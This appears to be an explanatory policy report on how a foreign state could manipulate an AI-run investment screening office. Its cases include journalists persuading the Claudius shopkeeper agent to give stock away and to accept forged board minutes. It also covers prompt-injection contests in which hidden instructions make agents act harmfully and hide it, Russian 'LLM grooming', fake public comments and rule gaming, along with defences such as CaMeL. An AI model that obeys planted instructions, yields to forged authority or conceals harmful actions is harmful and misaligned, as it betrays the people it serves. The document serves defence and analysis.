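Claudius started with $1,000 and instructions to make a profit. It searched the web for products, set the prices and haggled with customers on Slack, the office chat system. A human had to approve each purchase in the first version, but in the second Claudius could place orders of up to $80 each by itself. The "machine" was a set of cabinets and a fridge with a touch screen. It had no sensors, so Claudius's only information about it came from what people typed or logged.

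The first version, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was strict while only a handful of colleagues were talking to it. It refused to order a PlayStation. Then Stern opened the channel to nearly 70 journalists. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a two-hour giveaway. Rob Barry, the director of data journalism, accused it of breaking a company rule he had made up and demanded that it stop charging, and it cut every price to zero.

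Claudius also agreed to order wine, a live fish and the PlayStation it had earlier refused to buy, and it gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red. (The headline gives the loss as hundreds of dollars, possibly because the newsroom returned the PlayStation.) A human still had to approve each order at that point, and this didn't prevent the purchases, though Stern had a better story if the experiment went wrong.

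For the second version, Anthropic switched to a newer model, Sonnet 4.5, and added a supervising agent called Seymour Cash, which acted as chief executive. Claudius began rejecting price cuts again. Long then produced a PDF purporting to show that the shop was a public-benefit corporation whose mission included fun for the paper's employees. She also forged the minutes of a board meeting, naming people in the Slack channel as board members. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour's power to approve decisions and stopped all for-profit sales.

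Claudius told Seymour that the minutes appeared to be fabricated and that this looked like attempted fraud. Seymour replied that Long must get one of four named colleagues to confirm the meeting, and that Claudius should accept no orders based on the minutes until then. After the two agents discussed the matter further, Seymour accepted the coup, and everything in the shop became free again.

The agents spotted the forgery and chose a sensible check, but then gave in. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius's *context window*, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once, had filled up, making it easier to lose track of goals and rules. Whatever the cause, the requirement for confirmation existed only as a message in the conversation, so Seymour, which had imposed it, could easily drop it.

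The shop's chain of command also existed only as text. Claudius apparently had no list of directors to check the minutes against, so Long could invent a board and fill it with her colleagues. If Seymour took its four names from the minutes, then Long had also chosen the witnesses.

A minister may lawfully suspend a public office's work or change its criteria, so the office can't guard against forged orders by ignoring all orders. The screening office should keep the list of who may give which orders in ordinary software outside the model, and that software should verify each order before it takes effect. A forged order would then be blocked even if the model accepted it as real.

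### What a newsroom prank can't show

A government can't use the trial to estimate how often such tricks succeed. Each version was run only once, with 2025 models, and Logan Graham, who heads Anthropic's red team, told the Journal that the model had fewer guardrails than the ones Anthropic's customers use. Anthropic had also invited the journalists to *red-team* the system, which means making authorised attacks to find its weaknesses. They could send as many messages as they liked without risking their jobs or a prison sentence. A front company would probably get only a few letters and a meeting, although it could spend months preparing them.

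Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers a longer trial of the same shopkeeper in the company's offices. The first phase lost money. Anthropic then gave Claudius newer models, a customer database, a web browser and constant access to what each item had cost, and weeks with a negative margin largely disappeared. One of the most effective changes was making Claudius follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before quoting them.

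The supervisor, Seymour, helped much less. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. But refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and Seymour approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it. Anthropic observes that Seymour shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same model.

Anthropic added no new defences against manipulation in this phase, and its own staff could still manipulate the agents. During a vote on what to call the chief executive, one employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name. Claudius believed it and, after a further suggestion, announced that an employee called Mihir was now the actual chief executive. The project's human overseers had to take back control. An agent that serves honest customers well may therefore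 still be easy for dishonest ones to manipulate, and a government that judged its screening office by how well it handled ordinary applications could miss this.

### How often do hidden instructions work?

Measurements of prompt injection are much better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which participants hid instructions in emails, web pages, code and other material that an agent had to read. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in most scenarios, leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. This concealment matters in an office where officials sign AI-written drafts, because an official who reads only the draft would see nothing wrong.

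464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time. A few skilled attackers had an outsized effect. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so attackers showed no sign of running out of ideas.

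The participants had some advantages over a real spy, because they could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. But each attack had to work in a single turn, without a follow-up message. Dziemian and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound for single-turn attacks of this kind and warn against reading them as a measure of any real deployment's security.

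The most worrying result for a government is that some attacks work on more than one model. When rerun, 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded against each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks collected against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A foreign service could therefore develop its attacks on the most resistant commercial model it can rent and expect many of them to work on a weaker one in a government office.

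Files may tempt attackers because attacks through them seem more likely to succeed. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts. Attacks through third-party material succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent.

The models in both contests are now old. Gray Swan, the security company that ran the 2026 competition, has turned successful attacks into a benchmark. Developers use it to estimate the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds in a given scenario. The newest figures come from the Opus 5 system card, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and the model summaries on Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026).

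| Model | Chance of success within 15 attempts | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.2% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7.1% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.0% | Anthropic |

The two figures for GPT-5.6 Sol show why this table is not a sound basis for ranking the companies. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks, some from a later round of the competition, while the tests in the Opus 5 card used 1,130 from the first round. OpenAI also tested Astra with its safeguards on, while Anthropic tested its models without extra safeguards. The improvement within each company is easier to trust. An attacker with a single attempt had a 0.2% chance of succeeding against Opus 5.

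*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's figures. A year earlier, Schneier had written that no AI agent was secure against prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, however, reports that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

A benchmark of recorded attacks also makes defences look stronger than they are, because a real attacker can invent new attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) found that attackers who adapted to published defences got past even some that had been reported to block every attack.

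Anthropic also tested Opus 5 with an automated attacker that Gray Swan had tuned against earlier models. The attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. When the model could reason before acting, only 0.56% of the attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. When Anthropic added *probes*, software that inspects incoming material for injected instructions, the attacker succeeded in four scenarios. In a separate test of agents using a web browser, attackers had ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios. They succeeded in 11 scenarios without safeguards and in none with Anthropic's full set, which also blocks dangerous actions by the agent.

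The gap between success in 0.56% of attempts and success in 13 of 40 scenarios matters when the attacker is a state, because a patient attacker needs only one success. The number of tries it gets depends on the office. Two hundred applications for the same port would look very strange, and a failed attempt leaves a hidden instruction with no innocent explanation in the company's own file. But if the office uses a commercial model, the attacker can buy access to the same model, practise on it, and submit only the version that works.

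In most of these tests, attackers tried to make agents leak data, damage systems or move money. A few of the competition's scenarios involved approval workflows, which are closer to a screening office's work, but none measured whether hidden text could make an agent slightly more lenient towards one class of buyer. These low success rates therefore don't show that such a bias is rare.

Hiding an instruction in a single port application no longer seems worth the risk against the best models. It may still be worth it against older or cheaper ones, as the drop in attack success rate from 83.2% to 7.1% between two versions of Haiku suggests. A government that freezes its model to prevent secret changes also keeps that model's weaknesses, so it should repeat these tests regularly and replace the model when it falls behind.

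### Keeping the evidence away from the controls

Better training makes an agent less likely to obey a hidden instruction. Developers can also build the agent so that obeying one would achieve little. Dziemian and colleagues recommend this second approach because some attacks work across many models, which suggests that the models share a weakness in how they follow instructions.

The best-known design is called CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) both describe how it works. In the screening office, it would go like this:

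1. A planning model receives only the office's own instructions and the task. It writes a short program that lists the steps, such as extracting the owners' names from the certificate, looking up each name in the company register and comparing the results. It never reads the buyer's documents.
2. A separate, quarantined model reads the documents and returns the items that the program asks for. It has no tools, so it can't search, send or approve anything.
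3. Ordinary software runs the program, records where each piece of data came from and applies fixed rules before every action. One rule might forbid sending confidential papers to an address that appears only in the buyer's file.

A hidden line telling the agent to skip the register no longer affects the plan, because the planning model finished the plan without seeing that line. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the prompt injections in AgentDojo, a standard set of test tasks for agents, while completing a comparable share of the tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* finds the loss in usefulness "comparatively modest" and expects it to shrink as models get better at planning.

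The loss would probably be greater in a screening office. An investigator who finds an unfamiliar lender in the buyer's accounts will want to look into that lender, but a planner that can't read the accounts can only follow leads its plan already covers. The office could have the quarantined model flag anything unexpected for a person to review, but this would be slower and would let an attacker swamp the staff with odd-looking files.

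CaMeL also protects actions better than it protects judgements. The quarantined model still reads the hostile text, and a hidden line could make it return the wrong owner's name or a flattering summary of the buyer. CaMeL would correctly record that this information came from the applicant, but if the final decision still relies on it, the attacker gets the permit without changing any step of the plan.

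### Permissions, signatures and a phone call

Limited permissions reduce what a deceived agent can do. The part of the screening office that reads applications doesn't need to be able to issue permits, edit the criteria or open other companies' files. But the limits have to cover the right powers. Claudius had an $80 cap on what it spent per order but was free to set prices, so the journalists could still empty the shop by getting it to cut prices to zero.

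Digital signatures help detect forged papers. A company register uses a secret key to compute a signature from the exact contents of a certificate. Anyone with the register's public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed this certificate and that nobody has altered it since. Changing one letter of the owner's name makes the check fail. Ordinary software runs this check, so no hidden text or clever argument can influence the result.

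The office has to get the public keys from a source it trusts and refuse any key that arrives with the application. Otherwise the forger can supply a matching key. It also needs an up-to-date list of cancelled keys, because a thief with a register's secret key could sign anything.

A valid signature proves only who issued a document and that its contents are unchanged. If the front company told the register that a local lawyer owned it, the register will sign that false statement in good faith. A hostile state may also control its own company register, and could have it issue a validly signed certificate naming any owner the state chooses.

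If a document or an order has no signature, the office can confirm it through a second channel that the sender doesn't control. For example, an official might phone the ministry about a suspicious emailed order, using a number from the office's own directory rather than the one in the email, which an attacker could have supplied.

A written rule isn't enough to ensure that an AI agent gets approval before acting. OpenAI gave its models a written policy saying when to pause and get the user's approval, then tested them in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. The policy cut unauthorised transactions by GPT-5.6 Sol from 38.0% to 7.4%, and by GPT-6 Astra from 6.8% to 4.3%. These weren't tests of forged orders, but they show that a written rule can greatly reduce a careless model's unauthorised transactions without eliminating them. A payment system that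 blocks every transaction until it is separately approved doesn't depend on the model following the rule.

### One forged certificate, two offices

Suppose the front company sends the screening office a forged certificate naming an allied pension fund as its owner. The company's business plan also contains a hidden instruction to treat the ownership as confirmed.

In an office without these defences, one agent reads everything and can issue permits. If the agent obeys the hidden line, it skips the register check and approves the sale. If it ignores the line, the forgery may still succeed, because the names and dates are consistent and the agent has no firm rule about which papers to check. If an official has to sign, the draft they see lists a pension fund as the owner.

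In the better-defended office, software checks the certificate before any model reads it, finds no valid signature from a recognised register and labels the ownership as unverified. The planning model has already included a register search in its plan, and the hidden line can't remove that step. The quarantined model reads the certificate and reports the pension fund as owner, which the system stores as the applicant's claim. The office then contacts the register at an address it already holds and learns that the register never issued the certificate. The permit software won't act on unverified ownership, so the case goes to an investigator, along with the forged certificate from the buyer's file.

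This outcome depends mostly on the signature check, the call to the register and the lock on permits. None of them requires the AI to notice that anything is wrong. Separating planning from reading mainly ensures that the agent can't skip the search.

A competent intelligence service would probably expect these checks and avoid forging anything. It could set up a real company with a hired owner, or get a certificate from a register it controls. Either would pass every check in the second office. The office could list the registers it trusts and require buyers who use any other register to provide bank records and proof of who is financing the purchase. Honest buyers from countries with poor registers would then wait longer, and investigators would still have to work out who was really paying for the port.

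## Can a foreign state mislead it with false public information or fake citizens?

The screening office's AI will also search the web to find out who is really paying for the port, and a hostile state can write some of what the AI finds. If the office asks the public for views, for instance on how large a foreign shareholding should count as control, the state can reply under thousands of invented or stolen names. It can do both without access to the office's computers and without filing an application.

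### Websites that hardly anyone reads

The Pravda network, which spread the false story about Diella's arrest, is the best-studied attempt to fill the web with material for AI. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, identified it in February 2024 and traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. Its sites draw on Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. Katharina Bews, a data journalist at the German broadcaster NDR, found that 80% of the German site's sources were Telegram channels, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. Some of these channels belonged to Russian state media, and others had names like "Lame Duck".

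The network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, but one of its English-language sites averaged only 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, concluded that the articles were probably meant for AI models and called the tactic *LLM (large language model) grooming*. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials in January 2025 that "we can actually change worldwide AI".

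Such articles can reach a model through its training data, like the poisoned documents described earlier. An agent can also find them with a search engine while working on a case and treat them as evidence. The second route is faster, because a page published today can affect a decision tomorrow. Dougan's boast shows that propagandists want to influence AI, but the two best-known attempts to find out whether they succeed reached different conclusions.

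### Why one audit found 33% and another 5%

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims spread by a Moscow-based network. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported that the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested four chatbots in April 2025 and found that only 5% of answers supported false claims. The AI Incident Database (2025) reproduces the full text of NewsGuard's audit, so readers can compare the two studies' methods.

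| | Sadeghi and Blachez | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each put in three ways | 13 questions, each put to every chatbot eight times |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| What counted as repeating a claim | Stating it as fact, or with only a caveat urging caution | Confirming it |
| Answers that repeated a claim | 33.55% | 5% |
| Answers that linked to Pravda sites | 12% | 8% |

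The two studies differ much less on how often chatbots linked to the network than on how often they repeated its claims, so much of the disagreement probably comes from how the researchers asked and scored the questions.

NewsGuard asked, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" The Ukrainian president had not banned Donald Trump's social network, which was never available in Ukraine, but six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether Zelensky had banned it and told the chatbots to begin with yes or no, which made the claim easier to reject. A third of NewsGuard's prompts also imitated someone trying to produce misinformation, and some of them included instructions for getting around the chatbots' safety rules. NewsGuard's McKenzie Sadeghi told DW that innocent questions produced misinformation too, so these prompts can't account for all of it.

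The choice of chatbots may also matter. In the second study, Gemini supported false claims in 13.5% of its answers, well above the average. Four chatbot brands appeared in both studies, but NewsGuard didn't publish separate results for each chatbot, so nobody can check how those four did in the first. Alyukov and colleagues, who list all their own prompts, fairly criticise NewsGuard for not releasing its full set.

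Alyukov and colleagues blame the remaining false answers on *data voids*, topics that reliable sources hardly cover, so a search returns whatever else exists. Of the 34 answers that linked to Pravda sites, 14 were responses to NewsGuard's questions and 20 to equally narrow ones, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological laboratories in Armenia. The three broad questions, on claims that major media had already debunked, produced no such links. They argue that if grooming had worked in general, the links would have appeared across all kinds of questions.

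Their study is small, with 13 questions asked in English on a single day, and they say they can't rule out a campaign aimed at particular data voids. But their explanation fits the pattern better than the idea that Russia has corrupted the models as a whole. That explanation is also reassuring for ordinary users, who rarely ask about obscure claims.

This is much less reassuring for the screening office, because almost all of its questions are about obscure subjects. For example, no reputable newspaper will have written about a company that a foreign intelligence service founded three years ago to buy a port. The state can create both the company and everything written about it online. It could also publish false stories about an honest rival so that the office rejects the rival, leaving the front company as the only bidder.

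### What the evidence looks like in 2026

The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a nonprofit that lists sites it considers risky, tested data voids directly in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). It asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media barely mention. Each model repeated the claims in about 70% of its 128 answers. This rate can't be compared directly with the 5%, because GDI chose the topics for their lack of coverage and also counted answers that attributed a claim to Moscow or warned about it. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48% of the answers that repeated it, or about a third of all its answers. Claude did so in 28% of the answers that repeated it, or about a fifth of all its answers.

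One question was whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says never happened. Mistral's eight answers ranged from finding no evidence of a capture to stating it as fact. An office that asked only once could have received any of these answers.

The British think tank Demos tested how AI models respond to claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, an organisation under EU sanctions that the Wagner mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin founded. Demos collected about 3,000 answers from five models, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). About one in six supported or amplified the foundation's claims, while 52% refuted them. Lasi.lv's *Pētījums* reports OpenAI's reply that the model Demos had used was already retired and had only ever been available to developers, not in ChatGPT. The model's retirement is a fair objection, but its restriction to developers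 would do little to reassure a government, which would probably use developer access to build its AI-run office too.

In a much larger study, NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence examined 31,739 AI answers to questions about elections in Latvia and Sweden. Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence* reports that, for Latvia, 34.6% of the answers in Russian cited at least one source that a hostile state owned or influenced, compared with 9.8% in English and 4% in Latvian. Only 44 of the 4,531 citations of such sources were to the Pravda network. The assistants cited the Russian foreign ministry, the state outlet Sputnik and long-established Russian-language sites far more often. The study counted citations, and an answer can cite Sputnik without repeating anything false.

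NDR's test also suggests that the network has little influence on chatbots for the amount it publishes. Its German site published more than 800,000 articles in three years, but chatbots cited the network in response to only two of 30 queries.

The American Sunlight Project estimates in *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* that people in the EU receive at least 500,000 Russian-influenced LLM answers about Ukraine every month. The estimate is shaky because it assumes that an 18% rate from another group's test questions also applies to the questions ordinary people ask.

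The newer studies suggest that the Pravda network is a minor source, and that models mostly pick up Russian claims from older state media and on topics nobody else covers. Exposure also depends heavily on the language of the search. If the port buyer's owners do business in Russian, the screening office has to search in Russian to learn about them, and those results will contain the most state-controlled material.

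### Lists of good and bad sources

An office can block known propaganda sites. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model trained without data from domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. Commercial chatbots don't reliably exclude sanctioned sites when they search the web. Reporters Without Borders asked six of them for news from sanctioned Russian outlets, and three produced full summaries with links and quotes, according to Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026). Some did so after reading pages that said the outlets were under sanctions.

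Even a list that keeps sites out of an AI's searches may not change its answers. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. Those sites appeared in the searches for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for only one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the false or contested claim was similar, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to rule out an effect. However, GDI licenses such lists to technology companies, so it had reason to hope for a better result.

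A likely explanation is that the same claims also appear on sites outside the list. The Pravda network republishes other people's falsehoods, so blocking it leaves the originals online. The network also keeps adding new domains.

NewsGuard reports that two of its data products "completely eliminated" false answers about a set of Russian claims when models were given them as guardrails, though NewsGuard sells this data. One of the products was a catalogue of claims it had already debunked, and no such catalogue can include a lie about a port buyer that somebody invented last week.

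A stricter office could accept only approved sources, such as official registers, court records and established newspapers. This would keep out most newly made sites, but the office would also miss a local reporter's story revealing who owns the buyer. False claims can also get in through approved sources. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had steadily cited Pravda sites, so a list that included Wikipedia would have let in some of those sites' claims.

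Whoever controls the list of approved sources controls what evidence reaches the office. A minister could remove a newspaper that keeps investigating his friends, which would change later decisions without anyone altering the model. A hostile state could buy a small approved newspaper or campaign to discredit the people who compile the list.

The people who make these lists are already political targets. According to the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), the US government barred its chief executive, Clare Melford, from travelling to the United States under a policy that a federal court has since stayed. People can also distrust list-makers for reasons unrelated to Russia. According to the Wikipedia entry *Global Disinformation Index*, GDI has received money from the British foreign ministry, and in 2022 it rated a third of the Italian news sites it examined as high-risk. An office that ignored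 a third of a country's news sites would miss a lot of accurate reporting.

Publishing the criteria and letting outlets appeal to a body outside the ministry would help. The office could also let the AI read unlisted sources for leads, but require confirmation before it bases a decision on them. The local reporter's story would then trigger an investigation, but so would a false story about an honest buyer, and investigators would have to spend time on both.

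### Counting origins instead of pages

If forty websites say that a respected family owns the buyer, a careless agent may treat this as forty confirmations. The office would trace each page's sources as far back as possible, compare wording and dates, and group the pages that depend on the same original. If all forty go back to one press release from the buyer, the office has only one source, which isn't independent.

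Current models can sometimes identify where a claim comes from and flag that it lacks independent confirmation. When GDI asked Claude about Volnoye, Claude repeated the Russian claim but added that every report it had found came from Russian state media quoting the defence ministry, and that it couldn't find independent confirmation. An office could require a statement like this for every important fact and have separate software check the links.

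The method is slow, and it penalises true stories that have only one origin, including many investigations based on a confidential witness. Hidden copying can also mislead it. A claim copied from a Telegram channel to a Pravda site and then to Wikipedia can look like three separate findings, particularly if an AI rewrites it at each step.

In the front company's case, tracing where information came from works better than a blocklist because nobody needs to have identified the propaganda site beforehand. But tracing can only show that independent evidence is missing. The safe rule then is for the office to treat the fact as unknown and ask for proof, even though many honest small companies have no press coverage either.

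### Eighteen million fake comments

A hostile state can use a consultation to address the office directly while posing as citizens. The best-documented example of mass fake comments comes from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecommunications regulator. In 2017 it asked for comments on repealing *net neutrality*, rules that stopped broadband providers from slowing or blocking websites. It received more than 22 million comments, and New York Attorney General Letitia James later found that about 18 million were fake, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021).

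Broadband for America, an industry group, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million of the fake comments, The Republic's *NY AG* reports. Its lobbying firm hired marketing companies that collect people's details, often by offering free gifts. These companies submitted comments in the names of real people who had never agreed to them. Investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, although those companies had ignored warning signs, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*. Three marketing companies paid $4.4 million in penalties and repayments.

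A domestic industry group ran this campaign, but a foreign state could have hired similar companies through a middleman, so it still shows how weak the comment process was. It doesn't show that the comments changed the decision. Fierce Network reports that the group wanted to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal, which suggests that it expected him to favour the repeal anyway.

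The 2017 campaign paid about 50 cents for each fake comment. A language model can now write such comments for far less and give each its own wording and life story, so searching for identical texts no longer exposes the fraud. But the 50 cents also covered real names and addresses, which AI does much less to make cheaper.

*Propaganda Forensics* (2026) examined a network of 84 propaganda websites and found that 50 had published at least one machine-written article with the AI's instructions still in it. One included a checklist item about portraying Putin positively. The operators evidently didn't proofread much, but a foreign service that did would leave fewer traces, so an office can't assume that its opponents will be careless.

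An AI that summarises a consultation could make the fraud more influential, for example by reporting that 80% of the public wants a looser definition of "control". It should at least never turn the number of submissions into a measure of public opinion. (The comments are also another place to hide instructions to the model.)

### Checking that each comment comes from a real person

The office could require people to prove that they sent the comments submitted in their names, for instance through a national digital identity or a code posted to their home. Checking only that the named person exists isn't enough, because Law&Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments* reports that about 8.5 million of the fake FCC comments used real people's names and personal information.

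Confirmation would have stopped most of that fraud, but a state could still pay real citizens to submit its text. Doing so would cost more per comment and create witnesses. That is an improvement, but it may not deter a state that needs only a few thousand comments on an obscure rule.

Identity checks also deter honest people. A port employee who knows something damaging about the buyer may keep quiet if the employer could find out. People without a digital identity cannot take part, and neither can many recent immigrants. The office would hold a list of who criticised each foreign purchase, and a hostile state would want to steal it.

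A separate agency can reduce the privacy problem by checking each person's identity and issuing an anonymous, single-use token. The office then knows that a comment came from a real person who hasn't commented before, but not who that person is. This works only if the agency can't link the tokens to the comments, and it doesn't help people without an accepted identity document.

### Asking a random sample of citizens

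An office can learn what the public thinks by choosing people to ask instead of counting submissions. It has to draw them from the population rather than from the submissions, because a random sample of 1,000 FCC comments would have contained about 820 fakes.

If the office instead drew 1,000 people at random from a population register and all of them answered, it could estimate the share who support a rule to within about three percentage points, 19 times out of 20. An attacker who sent 18 million comments wouldn't change that estimate. If a foreign state had secretly recruited 500 people in a country of ten million, there would be only about a 5% chance that any of them were in the sample.

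The attacker would then have to tamper with the register or the draw, or find and pressure the people chosen. The office should therefore keep their names secret until they have answered, and let outsiders check that the draw was random.

Many people won't respond, and those who do may differ from the rest. Most will know little about port ownership, so the office would need to give them balanced information, and whoever writes it gains influence over the answers. The method also shuts out anyone who isn't drawn, such as an engineer who knows that the buyer's cranes can be controlled from abroad.

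For that reason the office should also keep an open channel for facts and arguments. It would judge each argument on its merits, so a million copies would carry no more weight than one. A foreign state could still submit a misleading argument, and someone would have to check it. The state could also spend years changing what citizens believe, and a random sample would then accurately measure the changed opinion.

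## What can an attacker do with an institution whose workings are public?

The front company's advisers will read whatever the screening office publishes. Doing so is free and legal, while planting false stories costs money and can leave traces. The office could publish its rules, its reasons for each decision, its logs, its code and system prompt, and its model's weights. Citizens have a good claim to all of these, because they should be able to check an office that can block the sale of a port.

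### Rules, and how to game them

If the office publishes its criteria, an honest buyer can tell in advance whether an application is worth making, and a court can check whether the office followed its own rules. An attacker also learns what the office measures, and can exploit this because the office usually can't measure what it cares about directly. To judge whether a hostile state would control the port, it has to rely on signs such as how long the buyer has been trading, where its directors live and which bank holds its money. A front company can arrange all of these without changing who gives it orders.

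*Gaming* means getting a better decision by changing the things a decision rule measures without changing what it is meant to measure. A response to a published rule isn't gaming if it improves what the rule is meant to measure. For example, if the rule rewards buyers for leaving the port's computers under a domestic operator's control, a buyer who does so makes the sale safer.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) point out in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* that standard methods for building a scoring rule assume people will keep behaving as they did before the rule existed. Finocchiaro, Maio and colleagues (2021) similarly observe in *Bridging Machine Learning and Mechanism Design towards Algorithmic Fairness* that machine learning traditionally treats people as data points without agency. A model trained on old port applications would learn which signs used to mark an honest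 buyer, but those signs become less reliable once buyers know the office looks for them.

In the economic theory of gaming, an applicant fakes a better score when the benefit exceeds the cost. Suppose the office scores buyers from 0 to 100 and approves anyone with 60 points. Approval is worth 100 to a buyer, and each faked point costs 5, including the risk of getting caught. The buyer can then afford to fake up to 20 points (100 ÷ 5), so buyers who merit only 40 pass. (A buyer who merits exactly 40 breaks even, and the example assumes that it goes ahead.)

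If a hostile state pays half the front company's costs, each faked point costs the company only 2.5. It can then afford 40 of them, so it passes with a merit of 20.

The office could raise the bar to 80. This would restore the original cut-off if faking cost every buyer 5 a point, because a buyer would then need a merit of 60 to reach 80. But the state-backed company needs a merit of only 40, and a buyer with a merit of 70 that refuses to fake loses its permit. The table shows the merit each kind of buyer needs.

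| Points required | Honest buyer | Buyer faking at 5 a point | State-backed buyer faking at 2.5 a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| 80 | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| 100 | 100 | 80 | 60 |

To ensure that the state-backed company passes only if its merit is at least 60, the office would have to require a perfect score from everyone. The office also can't see which buyers are subsidized, so a score of 60 could come from an honest buyer who merits 60 or a front company that merits 20. Björkegren and colleagues cite theoretical work by Frankel and Kartik showing that hidden differences in the cost of faking "muddle" what a score reveals.

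A state may also value the port more than any commercial buyer does, for example because its navy wants access. If approval is worth 300 to the state, it can afford 60 faked points even at the full price of 5 per point, which is enough for its company to clear the original bar with no merit.

Keeping the rule secret makes faking more expensive. Suppose the company knows that one of four qualities earns points, but not which one. It has to fake all four, so each useful point costs 20 instead of 5, and without a subsidy it can afford only five points. This protection lasts until the company finds out which quality counts.

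Björkegren and colleagues write that companies usually keep their decision rules secret and update them regularly. They consider this risky because applicants can learn a rule from third parties, the law may require its owner to explain it, and the owner may take years to notice that someone has gamed it. They instead propose a rule that accounts for how hard it is to fake each thing it measures, which they tested on phone users in Kenya.

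### A poverty score in Colombia

Colombia has the best-documented case of officials gaming a formula after learning it. In the 1990s the government began scoring families from 0 (the poorest) to 100, using door-to-door interviews about housing, utilities, education, earnings and family members. In towns, families with a score of 47 or below could get subsidised health insurance. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the scoring program, but municipalities did the interviews and entered the answers. Some time after July 1997, the national planning agency gave municipal officials the formula in a presentation and a pamphlet.

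*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) examined the records of about 18 million people in urban areas from 1994 to 2003. Without manipulation, the number of people should change smoothly from one score to the next. Until 1997 there was no clear jump at the eligibility limit of 47. From 1998 far more people scored just below the limit than just above it, and the gap grew over the following years.

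They then checked for innocent explanations, such as Colombia's 1999 recession. When they applied the formula to separate household surveys, where respondents had no benefit to gain, they found no jump at 47, even in 2003. They also worked through the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers and found that the formula doesn't naturally produce a cluster there.

The cheating was sometimes crude. About 415,000 people had answers suspiciously similar to those of others in the same place and month, and 97% of them scored below 47. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day and gave them all a score of 31. The recorded scores mostly matched the recorded answers, so the cheats had usually changed the answers and let the program calculate a false score.

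In a rough calculation, Camacho and Conover estimate that about three million people had their scores changed, at a cost of about 7% of the health and social security budget. They had no comparison group of municipalities that never received the formula. During those years people were also learning that they needed a low score, not just an interview, which gave politicians another reason to cheat. Officials already had the scoring program and could perhaps have found by trial and error which answers gave a low score, so the formula's release probably made cheating easier rather than making it possible.

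The people who cheated in Colombia were mostly inside the system, and the jump in scores at the cut-off was larger where elections for mayor were closer, which suggests that they wanted votes. A foreign state would have to fake its own company's papers or recruit an official. It would also be harder to catch, because one false port application wouldn't show up in a graph the way three million altered scores did. But a front company that knows the cut-off has the same reason as the Colombian officials to aim for a score just on the right side of it.

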